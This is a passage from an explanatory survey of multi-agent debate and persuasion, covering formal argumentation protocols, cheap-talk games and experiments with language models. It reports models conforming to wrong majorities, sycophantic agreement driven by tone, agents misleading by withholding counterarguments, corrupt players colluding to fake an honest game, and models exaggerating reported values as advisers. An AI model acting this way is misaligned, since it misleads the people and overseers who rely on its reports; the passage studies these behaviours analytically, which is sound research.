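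One of the largest gains comes from logic puzzles. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave puzzles to teams of small models, usually three, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Every character in a puzzle is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either), and the models had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. Each model first proposed a full solution on its own. The models then discussed the characters one at a time, and each could revise its answer after hearing the other models. A final vote settled each role, and a supervising model broke ties.

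| Characters in the puzzle | Puzzles solved by the initial vote | Puzzles solved after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% |

These gains are far too large to be chance, but they overstate what the exchange of arguments achieved. The initial vote was a weak baseline. On the four-character puzzles, it did worse than the 35% that models solved on average by themselves, probably because two weak models could outvote a strong one. Debate also gave the models more time to think, and Wu and colleagues did not test how well each model would do if it reconsidered its solution alone for as long. Some of the improvement may have come from going through the characters one by one, and some from weaker models adopting the strongest model's answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that a team's performance was limited by its strongest member.

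Debate could help with the puzzles for a different reason than in Black's setting. Every model had all the premises from the start, so they had no facts to pool. But they reasoned poorly, and one could find a contradiction that another had missed. Black's agents never miss anything, so they can gain only from each other's beliefs.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters on 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement and safety. Each debate had three copies of the same model and lasted three rounds. The study also included a comparison that the puzzle study lacked, a "reflection" condition in which the copies reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. The accuracy figures below cover the multiple-choice questions that had a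 reference answer and to which every copy gave a readable reply.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the initial vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (inconclusive) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Debate therefore improved the groups' accuracy slightly at best, and made them agree on a wrong answer more often. Compared with reflection, in which a model's copies reconsider their answers alone, debate had an inconclusive effect on accuracy for Qwen and Gemma. It helped Llama more clearly, but only because reflection lowered Llama's accuracy.

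### How honest agents mislead one another

Nobody in these experiments tells the models to deceive, and they can fail without any wish to. One way is through *conformity*, which means giving way to the majority because it is the majority. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, A and B, and each agent is right 70% of the time when it works alone. An agent that favours A hears two others say B. If all three worked independently, its own opinion cancels out one of the others, and the remaining opinion makes B 70% likely. But if one of those two only copied the other, there is just one independent opinion for each answer, so A and B are equally likely. An agent that mistakes the copy for an independent opinion will give up A too easily.

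In the logic puzzles, models that began a round in a correct majority were still right at the end more than 97% of the time. Models that began in a wrong majority rarely corrected themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one of its teams. Reversing a wrong majority nevertheless improved a team's final accuracy at least as much as any other kind of change in position.

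Batra and colleagues find a similar pull toward the majority. In debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended in unanimity, the group settled on the majority's initial answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. That is often the right choice, since the majority is usually more accurate than the minority. But when the group agreed on a wrong answer, that answer had most often come from the initial majority.

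Conformity breaks the assumption of correct inference, because in Black's system only a counterargument can defeat an argument, and an agent gains nothing by repeating what another has said. Conformity can also break the assumption of full disclosure, because an agent that has adopted another's answer may stop arguing for its first one.

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever view another party expresses, distorts the public record instead. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models discuss 50 survey questions on social and political issues. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. At each turn, a model received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test the other's position, or neither. It then wrote a reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering, and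 gave its current answer to the survey question.

With no instruction about tone, the models strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they answered, depending on the committee. The range was 71% to 96% with friendly instructions and 10% to 19% with hostile ones. An outside model that read the replies mostly confirmed these ratings. Yet the models ended with the same survey answer they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons across the committees.

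Some of this agreement was surely sincere. The rating concerned the other model's message, and a model can accept a correction to its reasons while keeping its answer. For example, two models both rejected the claim that a university education matters more for boys, but one challenged the other's premise that university is a fundamental right, and the other conceded. Still, a rating that depends so heavily on tone is poor evidence of how a model assesses an argument. Black's honesty assumption requires that an agent's commitments come from its beliefs, so a model that answers "strongly agree" because it has been told to be friendly does not meet it.

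The survey questions have no correct answer, so Qian did not measure accuracy, and an agent that kept its opinion was not making a mistake. These stable answers contrast with the convergence that Batra and colleagues observed. The two studies used different models, questions and debate lengths, any of which could explain the contrast.

Shared errors are harder to notice, because they look like corroboration. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time and all three are wrong together only 2.7% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, the vote is right just 70% of the time and all three are wrong in the remaining 30%. Batra and colleagues measure this dependence by the number of *effective independent voters*,

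n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right. With ρ = 0 the three agents count as three voters, and with ρ = 1 they count as one.

On questions that the copies initially disagreed about, twelve rounds of debate reduced the three copies to between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97. Reflection left between 1.70 and 2.10 effective voters. The models in the debate lost nearly all their independence and gained almost no accuracy. Low independence is not bad in itself, since agents that had all found the same proof would also count as a single voter, and Black's agents always finish with the same tree.

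Two agents can share an error without breaking any of the four assumptions. If both start with the same false belief, it belongs to Σ, and a perfect inquiry will preserve it unless some other belief contradicts it. If a model instead adopts another's mistake during a debate, the assumption of correct inference has failed.

Wrong answers spread between agents when they come with fluent reasoning. To find out what makes a message persuasive, Batra and colleagues showed models either a peer's bare answer or the peer's reasoning without the final answer line. For Qwen3.5-9B, the bare answer multiplied the odds of choosing the peer's answer over its own by about 1.8, and the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. This is useful when the reasoning is sound, but a peer can also write a plausible case for a wrong answer. Qian cites earlier work in which models abandoned correct answers when a partner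 pushed back with invalid arguments.

Models often seem to decide before they have written out any check of what they read. Batra and colleagues interrupted models that were about to change their answers and made them choose immediately after reading the latest messages. In debates, the forced choice already matched the later answer in 65% of cases for Qwen, 52% for Llama and 49% for Gemma. In the reflection condition, the figures were 22%, 35% and 13%. A model may check some of what it reads without writing the check down, so an early choice is not necessarily careless. But when a model has chosen early, the reasons it writes afterwards are weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

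The ability to tell good arguments from bad ones seems to matter a great deal. Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the arguments in the puzzle debates. Models that followed highly rated arguments were right more than 90% of the time, while most of those that did not were right less than 55% of the time. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since sound arguments in a logic puzzle usually lead to the right answer. In the eight-character puzzles, the teammates of a strong model, GPT-5-mini, were right 80% of the time after it gave highly rated arguments. The teammates of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini were right 93% of the time after it did the same. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models could not recognise good arguments. But the teams also had different members, which could explain some of the difference.

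The assumption of an agreed ranking fails as well. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two messages, so that a model saw a peer's words as its own earlier opinion and its own words as the peer's. The text of each message stayed the same. The new label roughly doubled the odds of choosing the peer's answer for Qwen, tripled them for Llama and nearly quadrupled them for Gemma, while moving the messages to a different place in the prompt made almost no difference. Each model therefore gives extra weight to whatever it takes to be its own view, so two models with the same arguments in front of them can rank those arguments differently. (Labels that describe a peer's expertise or track record can also change the weight of its message.)

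### Differences between agents, and responsibility for checking

If models with the same information and habits gain little from debate, one remedy is to make them less alike. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, tests this idea. It starts from the theory of cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others. They argue that people are lazy when they produce arguments and demanding when they judge other people's, so a group can reason better than its members do alone. In one well-known logic test, about 90% of individuals fail, but small groups succeed 70% to 80% of the time if at least one member has the right insight.

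Pecher reports that debate among a deliberately varied set of models significantly improved their accuracy on questionnaires, even when individual models performed poorly. Pecher attributes the inconsistent results of earlier experiments to their use of teams of large, similar models that were told to cooperate and did too little to challenge weak arguments. Agents that share a goal can still challenge each other's weak arguments, as a devil's advocate does.

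The logic puzzles support a weaker version of the claim. Wu and colleagues found that variety brought modest gains when a team included strong reasoners, but could not make up for weak reasoning in a team without them. The share of roles identified correctly was also about 8.5 percentage points higher on puzzles where the models began without a majority, with the other measured factors held constant. Early disagreement may have given the models something to examine, or kept them from settling too quickly on a wrong majority answer.

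Telling a model to disagree seems to achieve much less. In another experiment, Qian secretly instructed one model to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The rate of strong agreement from the model that received this reply fell from 50% to 6%, but it changed its answer to the survey question in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the natural debates. Committees that mixed models from different developers argued more but did not change their answers more often.

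Models changed their minds when a peer brought up something they had overlooked. In one debate, a model switched after the other pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question. Qian therefore recommends giving agents different information, environments or tools instead of relying on differences in their behaviour, although the study did not test this approach. The recommendation fits Black's system well, where P and C can help each other only because one has the observations and the other has the rules.

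Agents with different information may still fail to use it. One risk is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. In the server example, P might notice the reboot and say nothing because checking the log seems to be C's job, while C assumes that P would have mentioned it. Each then closes the dialogue with something relevant unsaid or unchecked, which breaks the assumption of full disclosure even though neither agent is dishonest or reasons badly about the disk.

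More conversation may not solve this problem, because each agent can keep assuming that another will do the checking. Making one agent responsible for checking may help more. Black's exhaustive strategy avoids the problem by requiring every agent to continue until it has nothing useful to add. Language-model agents have no such requirement unless a designer adds it.

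## Persuasion between agents that disagree

In an inquiry, both agents are looking for an answer, whereas in a persuasion one agent already has a claim and wants the other to accept it. The other may not want to be persuaded. Black's strategy makes each agent contribute everything relevant, but an agent that wants to win has reason to be more selective. The outcome then depends on what each agent is willing to assert, what it withholds, and what would make the other accept its assertions.

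### When an agent may assert or accept a claim

Parsons and colleagues build persuasion from the four moves described earlier: assert, accept, challenge and question. There is no move for retracting, so whatever an agent has asserted or accepted stays in its commitment store.

Each agent also has one *attitude* for asserting claims and another for accepting them. An attitude is a test that a claim p must pass before the agent asserts or accepts it. The agent applies the test using its own beliefs and the other agent's commitments. There are three tests, each with one name for speakers and another for hearers. The last two columns show whether f, the claim that the disk is faulty, passes each test. In both columns, the agent has the disk argument and knows that a reboot makes the sensor unreliable.

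| Test for a claim p | Speaker | Hearer | f, if the agent knows of the reboot | f, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has an argument for p | Confident | Credulous | Passes | Passes |
| It has an argument for p, and no stronger argument for ¬p | Careful | Cautious | Passes | Passes |
| It has an acceptable argument for p | Thoughtful | Skeptical | Fails | Passes |

A confident or careful agent may therefore assert f while knowing about the reboot, and a thoughtful agent may not. The careful agent looks only for arguments against the conclusion. Nothing in the example supports ¬f, so f passes even though the agent has a strong argument against the premise s, that the sensor is sound. (A careful agent could not assert s as a claim of its own. But Parsons and colleagues let an agent that has asserted a claim produce its support on demand, so s can still come in that way.)

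A thoughtful agent may sometimes assert a claim that a careful agent may not, so thoughtful agents are not simply stricter. A claim can have an acceptable argument despite a stronger argument for its negation, provided that a still stronger argument undercuts the argument for the negation. Parsons and colleagues also consider a "querulous" hearer, which requires an acceptable argument for every premise, for every premise of those arguments, and so on. They prove that it would accept exactly what a skeptical hearer accepts.

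### The persuasion protocol

Suppose P wants to persuade C of p. The protocol runs as follows:

1. P asserts p.
2. C accepts p if its attitude allows. If not, C asserts ¬p if it can, and otherwise challenges p.
3. If C asserts ¬p, the agents swap roles and return to step 2 with ¬p in place of p.
4. If C challenges p, P asserts the support for p, and C responds to each formula in it as in step 2.
5. C accepts p if its attitude now allows. Otherwise the dialogue ends.

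An agent concedes if it cannot make the move the protocol calls for, or if it has accepted everything the other agent has asserted. The dialogue also ends if an agent repeats a move.

In the original server example, P holds s and s → f, and C holds r and r → ¬s. Suppose both agents are thoughtful when they speak and skeptical when they listen. P asserts f. C has no argument for or against f, so it challenges f, and P responds by asserting s and s → f. C has a stronger argument against s, so it asserts ¬s and supports it with r and r → ¬s. P finds this argument acceptable, accepts ¬s, and concedes.

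Now suppose P has read the log and holds all four formulas, while C has only the rule r → ¬s and does not know about the reboot. P is confident when it speaks. It asserts f, C challenges, and P asserts s and s → f without mentioning r. C is still skeptical, but it cannot build a counterargument, so it accepts both premises and then f. A skeptical agent can test an argument only against what it knows and what the speaker has disclosed.

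Parsons and colleagues say that an agent *misleads* another if it convinces the other of something it would not itself accept. If P is skeptical as a hearer, it has just misled C. Yet in one proposition, they claim that an agent can convince a skeptical hearer of p only if the two agents' combined arguments include an acceptable one for p. Here the combined arguments include no acceptable one for f. The proof is wrong because they consider the counterarguments the hearer already has but overlook those the speaker withholds. Elsewhere they acknowledge that even a demanding hearer can be misled when it lacks the information to check what it hears.

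One remedy is to allow only agents that are thoughtful speakers and skeptical hearers. Parsons and colleagues prove that such an agent convinces another of p only if p is acceptable to both of them after the dialogue. But p can be acceptable to both even when their combined beliefs would give them reason to reject it. Suppose P holds s, s → f and r, while C again holds only r → ¬s. P does not know that the reboot matters, so f is acceptable to P, and P asserts it in good faith. C finds nothing wrong with the support and accepts f. The protocol requires P to give only the support for its claim, so r, which C would need to argue against s, never comes up. In Black's warrant inquiry, C would have asked about r → ¬s before the dialogue closed.

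The protocol's rigidity ensures that it always terminates and that the number of moves grows at most in proportion to the size of the larger knowledge base. Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that if C has a stronger counterargument, P gets no real chance to argue about the grounds for that counterargument. They also point out that P bears the burden of proof, so if the two sides have equally strong arguments, C stays unconvinced and P has failed. P can persuade C only by giving it new information. It cannot, for example, persuade C to trust the sensor more than the log, because the protocol treats the ranking of beliefs as fixed.

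A short dialogue can still take a very long time to compute. A problem is in *NP* if a proposed solution is quick to check, though finding one may be slow. Deciding whether a knowledge base yields any argument for a claim is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly. Deciding whether an argument has an undercut is equally hard. Even confident and credulous agents therefore face an intractable task in the worst case, and thoughtful and skeptical ones have more to check. Parsons and colleagues suggest using a simpler logical language, in which proofs are quick to find but agents can express less.

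### Choosing what to disclose

P won in the second example by leaving something out. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, study this kind of choice as a game. Each player has private arguments that the other doesn't know, and both can see a common pool. The players take turns adding private arguments to the pool, and a player loses if it cannot change the verdict on the disputed claim in its favour on its turn.

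An agent has to be selective about what it discloses because the other side can use that information against it. In an example that Governatori and colleagues take from earlier work, investigators find a suspect's ID card near the scene of a murder. The suspect says that someone had stolen the card. When accused of being the only person near the scene, he says that he was at a facility at the time. But the facility admits nobody without an ID card, so his alibi contradicts his claim that the card had been stolen.

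A player can lose an argument by saying too much or too little. Governatori and colleagues describe one case in which a player wins with a single rule but loses by playing a second line of reasoning to the same conclusion, because an intermediate step gives the opponent a premise they need. In another case, the single rule loses, and the player needs a further rule to block the opponent's reply.

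An agent can choose better if it has a model of its opponent, meaning an estimate of what the opponent knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, designed a game to test this. A persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals, each of which affects three attributes, such as AI safety and the speed of AI development. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target at first prefers one of the other two proposals, and if it learned everything, it would prefer the remaining one. It will choose the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts and not too much else. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), an earlier study of the same game, describes how a persuader that reveals too much can no longer win.

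In the first experiment, the target was a bot that, like the formal agents, was immune to rhetoric and changed its choice only when new information gave it a reason to. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, excelled when it could see the bot's information and preferences, but did no better than chance when it had to find them out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. But when the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people through rhetoric without working out what they know or want.

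Hearers may also resist for reasons other than missing information. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) gives each simulated hearer one of four hidden kinds of resistance: a firm conviction, a view tied to its identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. Evidence is the right approach for a hearer with a firm conviction. A hearer that dislikes pressure resists it however good the argument is, and repeating the argument makes it more stubborn. These reactions come from the instructions in the hearer's prompt, so they show what a persuader would need to infer, but not how often real agents behave this way.

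### Hard games and corrupt players

An agent may know its goal and still struggle to find a winning move. Under the definition of acceptability used here, Governatori and colleagues show that deciding whether a player has a move that changes the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Checking the effect of one set of arguments can be fast, but a player with 30 private arguments has more than a billion sets to choose from.

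Governatori and colleagues try to use this kind of difficulty as a safeguard. Their players argue on behalf of clients and may be corrupt. In *espionage*, a player learns the opponent's private arguments and looks for a strategy that wins against every reply. Deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete, which most complexity theorists believe makes it even harder than NP-complete problems. A spy would therefore have to solve a harder problem than an honest player.

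In *collusion*, both players agree on who will win and try to make the game look honest. The designated loser might play an unnecessary argument that later disables its own best reply. An auditor can prevent this by forbidding arguments that a player does not need for its immediate aim. The rule does not disadvantage an honest player, who can replace any move containing unneeded arguments with one that omits them and is at least as good.

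But no set of fair rules can expose all collusion. Sometimes a player has two reasonable moves, one of which loses, and an auditor cannot forbid the losing move without also forbidding an honest mistake. Governatori and colleagues therefore rely on collusion being difficult. Under the rule against unneeded arguments, arranging a plausible game with a chosen winner is harder in the worst case than playing honestly. This offers little protection in a small dispute, because two corrupt agents arguing over the four formulas in the server example could try every possible game almost instantly.

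### When hiding arguments does not pay

A designer might prefer rules that give agents no reason to hide anything. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, 2009) investigates when this is possible. In its setting, every agent submits a set of arguments, and a procedure determines which are acceptable. Each agent cares about one *focal argument* and wins if the procedure accepts it. The procedure is *strategy-proof* if no agent can do better than by submitting exactly the arguments it has, whatever the others submit.

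The mechanism is not strategy-proof in general. Suppose argument a defeats b, b defeats c, and c defeats d. Agent X has a and d, Y has only b, and Z has only c. X wants d accepted. If everyone submits all their arguments, a defeats b, so c survives and defeats d. If X hides a, b survives and defeats c, so d is accepted.

Hiding an argument never benefits an agent if no agent has an argument that attacks its own focal argument, directly or through a chain with an odd number of defeats. X does not meet this condition, because the chain from a to d has three defeats. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If X also had an argument e that defeats c, then d would be accepted even if X revealed a, so X would gain nothing by hiding a.

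In the server example, the condition fails when P knows about the reboot, because P can then build the reboot argument, which defeats the disk argument that P wants accepted. If only C can build the reboot argument, P gains nothing by staying silent. An agent is therefore tempted to hide information exactly when it knows something that damages its own position.

Rahwan and colleagues also let agents lie by submitting arguments they do not have. Honesty is then certain to be the best policy if a second condition also holds: no argument that an agent lacks could defend its focal argument, directly or through a longer chain. This condition would fail if P could invent a record showing that the reboot log was wrong. Governatori and colleagues comment that honesty is the best policy in this setting only under very restrictive circumstances, and they treat hiding as a normal part of adversarial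 argument.

### Thinking, persuading and resisting

Researchers cannot know in advance how readily a language model will accept a claim, so they have to measure what changes its answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, examined how explicit thinking affects persuasion. Some models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the researchers could switch this on or off in three of the seven models tested. The models tried to persuade one another in pairs. On multiple-choice questions of fact, the researchers gave the persuader a wrong answer and told it to assume the answer was true and argue for it. The target had always answered correctly at first. A second set of tests used 1,000 claims about matters of opinion.

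Thinking by itself did not make a persuader more effective. When the persuader thought but sent only its final argument, the rate at which targets adopted the wrong answer fell by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and rose by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking about a false answer leads the persuader to write an argument that contradicts itself. When the persuader sent its thinking along with the argument, targets adopted the wrong answer 21 points more often on average than when it withheld it.

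To find out why, the researchers replaced the thinking with other text. These results come from one pair of models, with Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the target.

| What accompanied the persuader's argument | Targets that adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random words and word fragments of the same length | 61.6% |
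| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

Random text, which contains no argument, had almost the same effect as the thinking. In the formal system, even a credulous agent needs an argument before it changes its mind, so extra words alone would not persuade it. Lengthening the random text from 20 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) raised the rate from 54.7% to 66.2%. Content still mattered, since another model's thinking made the message less persuasive than no thinking, probably because it conflicted with the rest of the message.

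Later work gives content a larger role. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 500 cases in which it seemed especially easy to sway, and varied what it read from other agents. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it saw only the answer, 78.2% when the answer came with empty reasoning that did nothing to solve the question, and 87.0% when it came with wrong reasoning about that specific question. The rates would be lower on ordinary questions, but the messages can still be compared. Specific wrong reasoning also worked better than empty reasoning on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. The effect of empty reasoning varied by model, so making a message longer does not persuade every model equally, and a relevant mistake seems to be more dangerous than empty reasoning.

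Extra text can also disrupt a model's own reasoning. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Ministral model abandoned correct answers to hard arithmetic problems 70% of the time after reading other agents' reasoning. The paper attributes part of the damage in its experiments to the longer prompt, regardless of what the other agents wrote. Some changes of answer that look like persuasion may therefore be closer to distraction.

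Thinking helped targets more consistently than persuaders. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, a target with thinking switched on adopted the wrong answer 3.4 points less often when the persuader hid its thinking, and 10.4 points less often when the persuader shared it. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step also helped, but less. But every target in the factual tests started with the right answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. The tests therefore measure resistance to bad arguments and provide little evidence about whether thinking helps a model recognise a good one.

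A changed answer does not always last, and persuasion is not always the cause. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) asked models for their view again after eight unrelated interactions. In the GPT and Mistral models it tested, every persuasion tactic produced more lasting changes than no tactic. The Llama model changed its stated view most often when nobody had tried to persuade it, so researchers without that comparison would have credited the tactics with changes that happened anyway.

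An argument can also become more or less persuasive when other agents pass it on. In one factual test, Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B in 54.2% of cases directly, but in only 19.6% when Llama-3-8B relayed the argument. On matters of opinion, Llama-3-8B persuaded DeepSeek-R1 in 10.9% of cases directly, 31.7% through two intermediaries, and 21.2% through three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that intermediaries may lose the technical detail a factual argument needs, but may restate an opinion in a style that better suits the final listener.

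As a defence, Zhao and colleagues added an instruction telling the target to identify misleading or irrelevant statements, explain why they should not count, and rely on its own knowledge. This reduced persuasion in every target they tested. They warn that it can also stop a model from accepting a useful correction, and that a persuader could adapt to it. A skeptical agent in the formal system would accept the correction if the argument for it survived every objection the agent could build, but the instruction makes the model more reluctant to change its answer whether or not the other agent is right.

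## How much an agent can credibly say when interests conflict

If only the speaker has seen the evidence, even a skeptical hearer has almost no way to check an argument, but it can still consider which messages someone with the speaker's interests would send, and when. Game theorists call messages *cheap talk* when sending them has no direct effect on payoffs, they bind nobody, and they cannot be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such messages can convey when the two parties want somewhat different things.

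Suppose P has tested every disk in a data centre and knows what share w of them is worn out. C decides what share a to replace. Before hearing from P, C considers every value of w between 0 and 1 equally likely. C wants a to equal w. P works for a disk seller and wants a to equal w + b, where b is P's *bias*, which both agents know. P does not want C to replace every disk, because obvious waste would drive the customer away. Each agent's loss is the squared difference between a and the value that agent wants, so C loses (a − w)² and P loses (a − w − b)².

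### Why C cannot learn the exact share

Let b be 0.12, and suppose C believes whatever number P reports. If half the disks are worn out, P wants C to replace 62% of all the disks, so it reports 0.62. Once C expects this, it subtracts 0.12 from every report, and P then does better by reporting 0.74. Each correction gives P a reason to exaggerate by another 0.12.

No equilibrium reveals w exactly when b is above zero, however P words its messages. If the messages did let C work out w exactly, C would always set a = w. P could then gain by sending the message that normally means w + b, because C would take the action P wants.

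P can still tell C roughly what w is. Given any two actions that its messages can lead C to choose, P prefers the one closer to w + b. As w rises, this preference switches only once, from the lower action to the higher one. The values of w that lead to a given action therefore form an unbroken interval. C learns from P's message only which interval w is in, and does best to choose the midpoint of that interval.

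These actions cannot be close together. Let t be the boundary between two neighbouring intervals. At w = t, P must be indifferent between the actions for those two intervals, so t + b lies halfway between them. The lower action is below t, so it is more than b below t + b, and the two actions are more than 2b apart. Only a limited number of such actions fit between 0 and 1.

Crawford and Sobel prove that communication takes this interval form under much more general assumptions about preferences and beliefs. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

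### How long the intervals are

Suppose two neighbouring intervals run from x to t and from t to y. C's actions are the midpoints, (x + t)/2 and (t + y)/2. Since t + b lies halfway between them,

t + b = (x + 2t + y)/4,

which rearranges to

y − t = (t − x) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. To see why the intervals have to grow, suppose b is 0.12 and the agents divide the range into two equal halves. C would choose 0.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high". If w were 0.4, P would want 0.52, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "high" when the truth was "low". Moving the boundary down removes this incentive to misreport, because "high" then covers more values and leads C to choose a lower action.

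If there are N intervals and the first has length L, their lengths add up to

N·L + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

L must be positive, so N(N − 1) must be less than 1/(2b). Solving for N gives the largest possible number of intervals,

N = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With b = 0.12, the expression inside the brackets is about 1.60, so N is 2. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the second has length 0.26 + 0.48 = 0.74.

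| | b = 0 | b = 0.04 | b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most intervals possible | No limit | 4 | 2 |
| Interval lengths | C learns w exactly | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.26, 0.74 |
| C's actions | a = w | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.13, 0.63 |
| C's average loss | 0 | 0.0132 | 0.0352 |
| P's average loss | 0 | 0.0148 | 0.0496 |
| P's loss if C could learn w exactly | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0144 |

A bias of 0.04 still allows four messages, but they cover intervals of very different widths. P can say precisely that almost no disks are worn out, while its top message covers nearly half the range. Once b reaches 0.25, N falls to 1 and P can convey nothing. The formula gives only the maximum number of intervals, and there are also equilibria with fewer, including one in which C ignores P entirely and loses 0.0833 on average.

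The last two rows show that C's distrust hurts P as well. With b = 0.12, P would lose much less if it could commit to telling the truth. But cheap talk is not binding, and if C believed P's exact reports, P would gain by inflating them.

### Language models in the adviser's place

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave P's role to eight language models. Four were conventional models, such as GPT-4o, and four were newer reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. In each of 39,569 calls, a model received the value of w to six decimal places, along with its bias and payoff rule, and wrote one short message. Some prompts told it to maximise its own payoff, some stressed honesty, and some did neither. A statistical program took C's place. It learned to estimate w from a new message by using the model's other messages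 and the true values of w behind them.

The researchers measured how much the messages revealed, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything, to the precision of twenty equal bins). The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its calls.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information revealed in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
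| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed somewhat less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they still revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows. Telling them to maximise their payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium allows.

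The models typically reported w + b instead of dividing the range into intervals. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of w + b.

Such a report can be false and still serve C better than a true one. If w is 0.50 and P reports 0.62, a C that knows about the offset subtracts 0.12 and recovers w exactly. In equilibrium, P would say that w is above 0.26, which is true but much less useful. Even a C that took 0.62 at face value would lose only 0.12² = 0.0144, less than the average of 0.0352 it loses in the best equilibrium.

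It is harder to say whether the models lied. A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, and P may not be asserting anything about w when it sends a bare "0.62". According to the prompts, the receiver would choose an action after reading the message, so P could equally be requesting the action 0.62, which would be an open statement of what it wants. If both agents know that P always adds 0.12, "0.62" may also have come to mean 0.50. But a receiver that does not know this convention will form a false belief.

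The exaggeration gained the models nothing in this experiment, because the program that stood in for C fitted its estimates to each model's actual messages and so corrected for it. The program would have corrected for a larger offset just as easily. Against such a receiver, P does best to reveal everything, and its loss is then only b². Using the equilibrium intervals would add C's error to that loss. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that models will stay this informative when vagueness would benefit them, a limit that Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge.

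### A faulty decoder, and a test of ability

In a further set of calls, the researchers told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. They wanted to know whether the models were unable to find this equilibrium or could find it but did not use it.

The researchers nearly reached the wrong result because of how their program read the messages. It took the first number in each message and estimated w from it with a single formula, which worked as long as models sent bare numbers. Given the hint, models began to mix formats, and the program put "Interval 7" (read as 7) and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" (read as 0.51) on the same scale. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the seven equilibrium intervals almost perfectly in 80% of its messages, but the program measured only two intervals and an information score of 0.17. When the researchers used a separate formula for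 each format, they measured six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. They also found that their original method for counting intervals penalised extra ones so heavily that it could never report more than two.

The researchers then added a check that needs no estimation. It searches each message for an interval and compares it with the equilibrium intervals. As a control, they repeated the calls with two intervals too many, a number for which no equilibrium exists. The table gives the range across the four positive biases.

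| Model | Stated a true equilibrium interval when told the right number | Did so when told the wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four conventional models | Under 1% | Under 1% |

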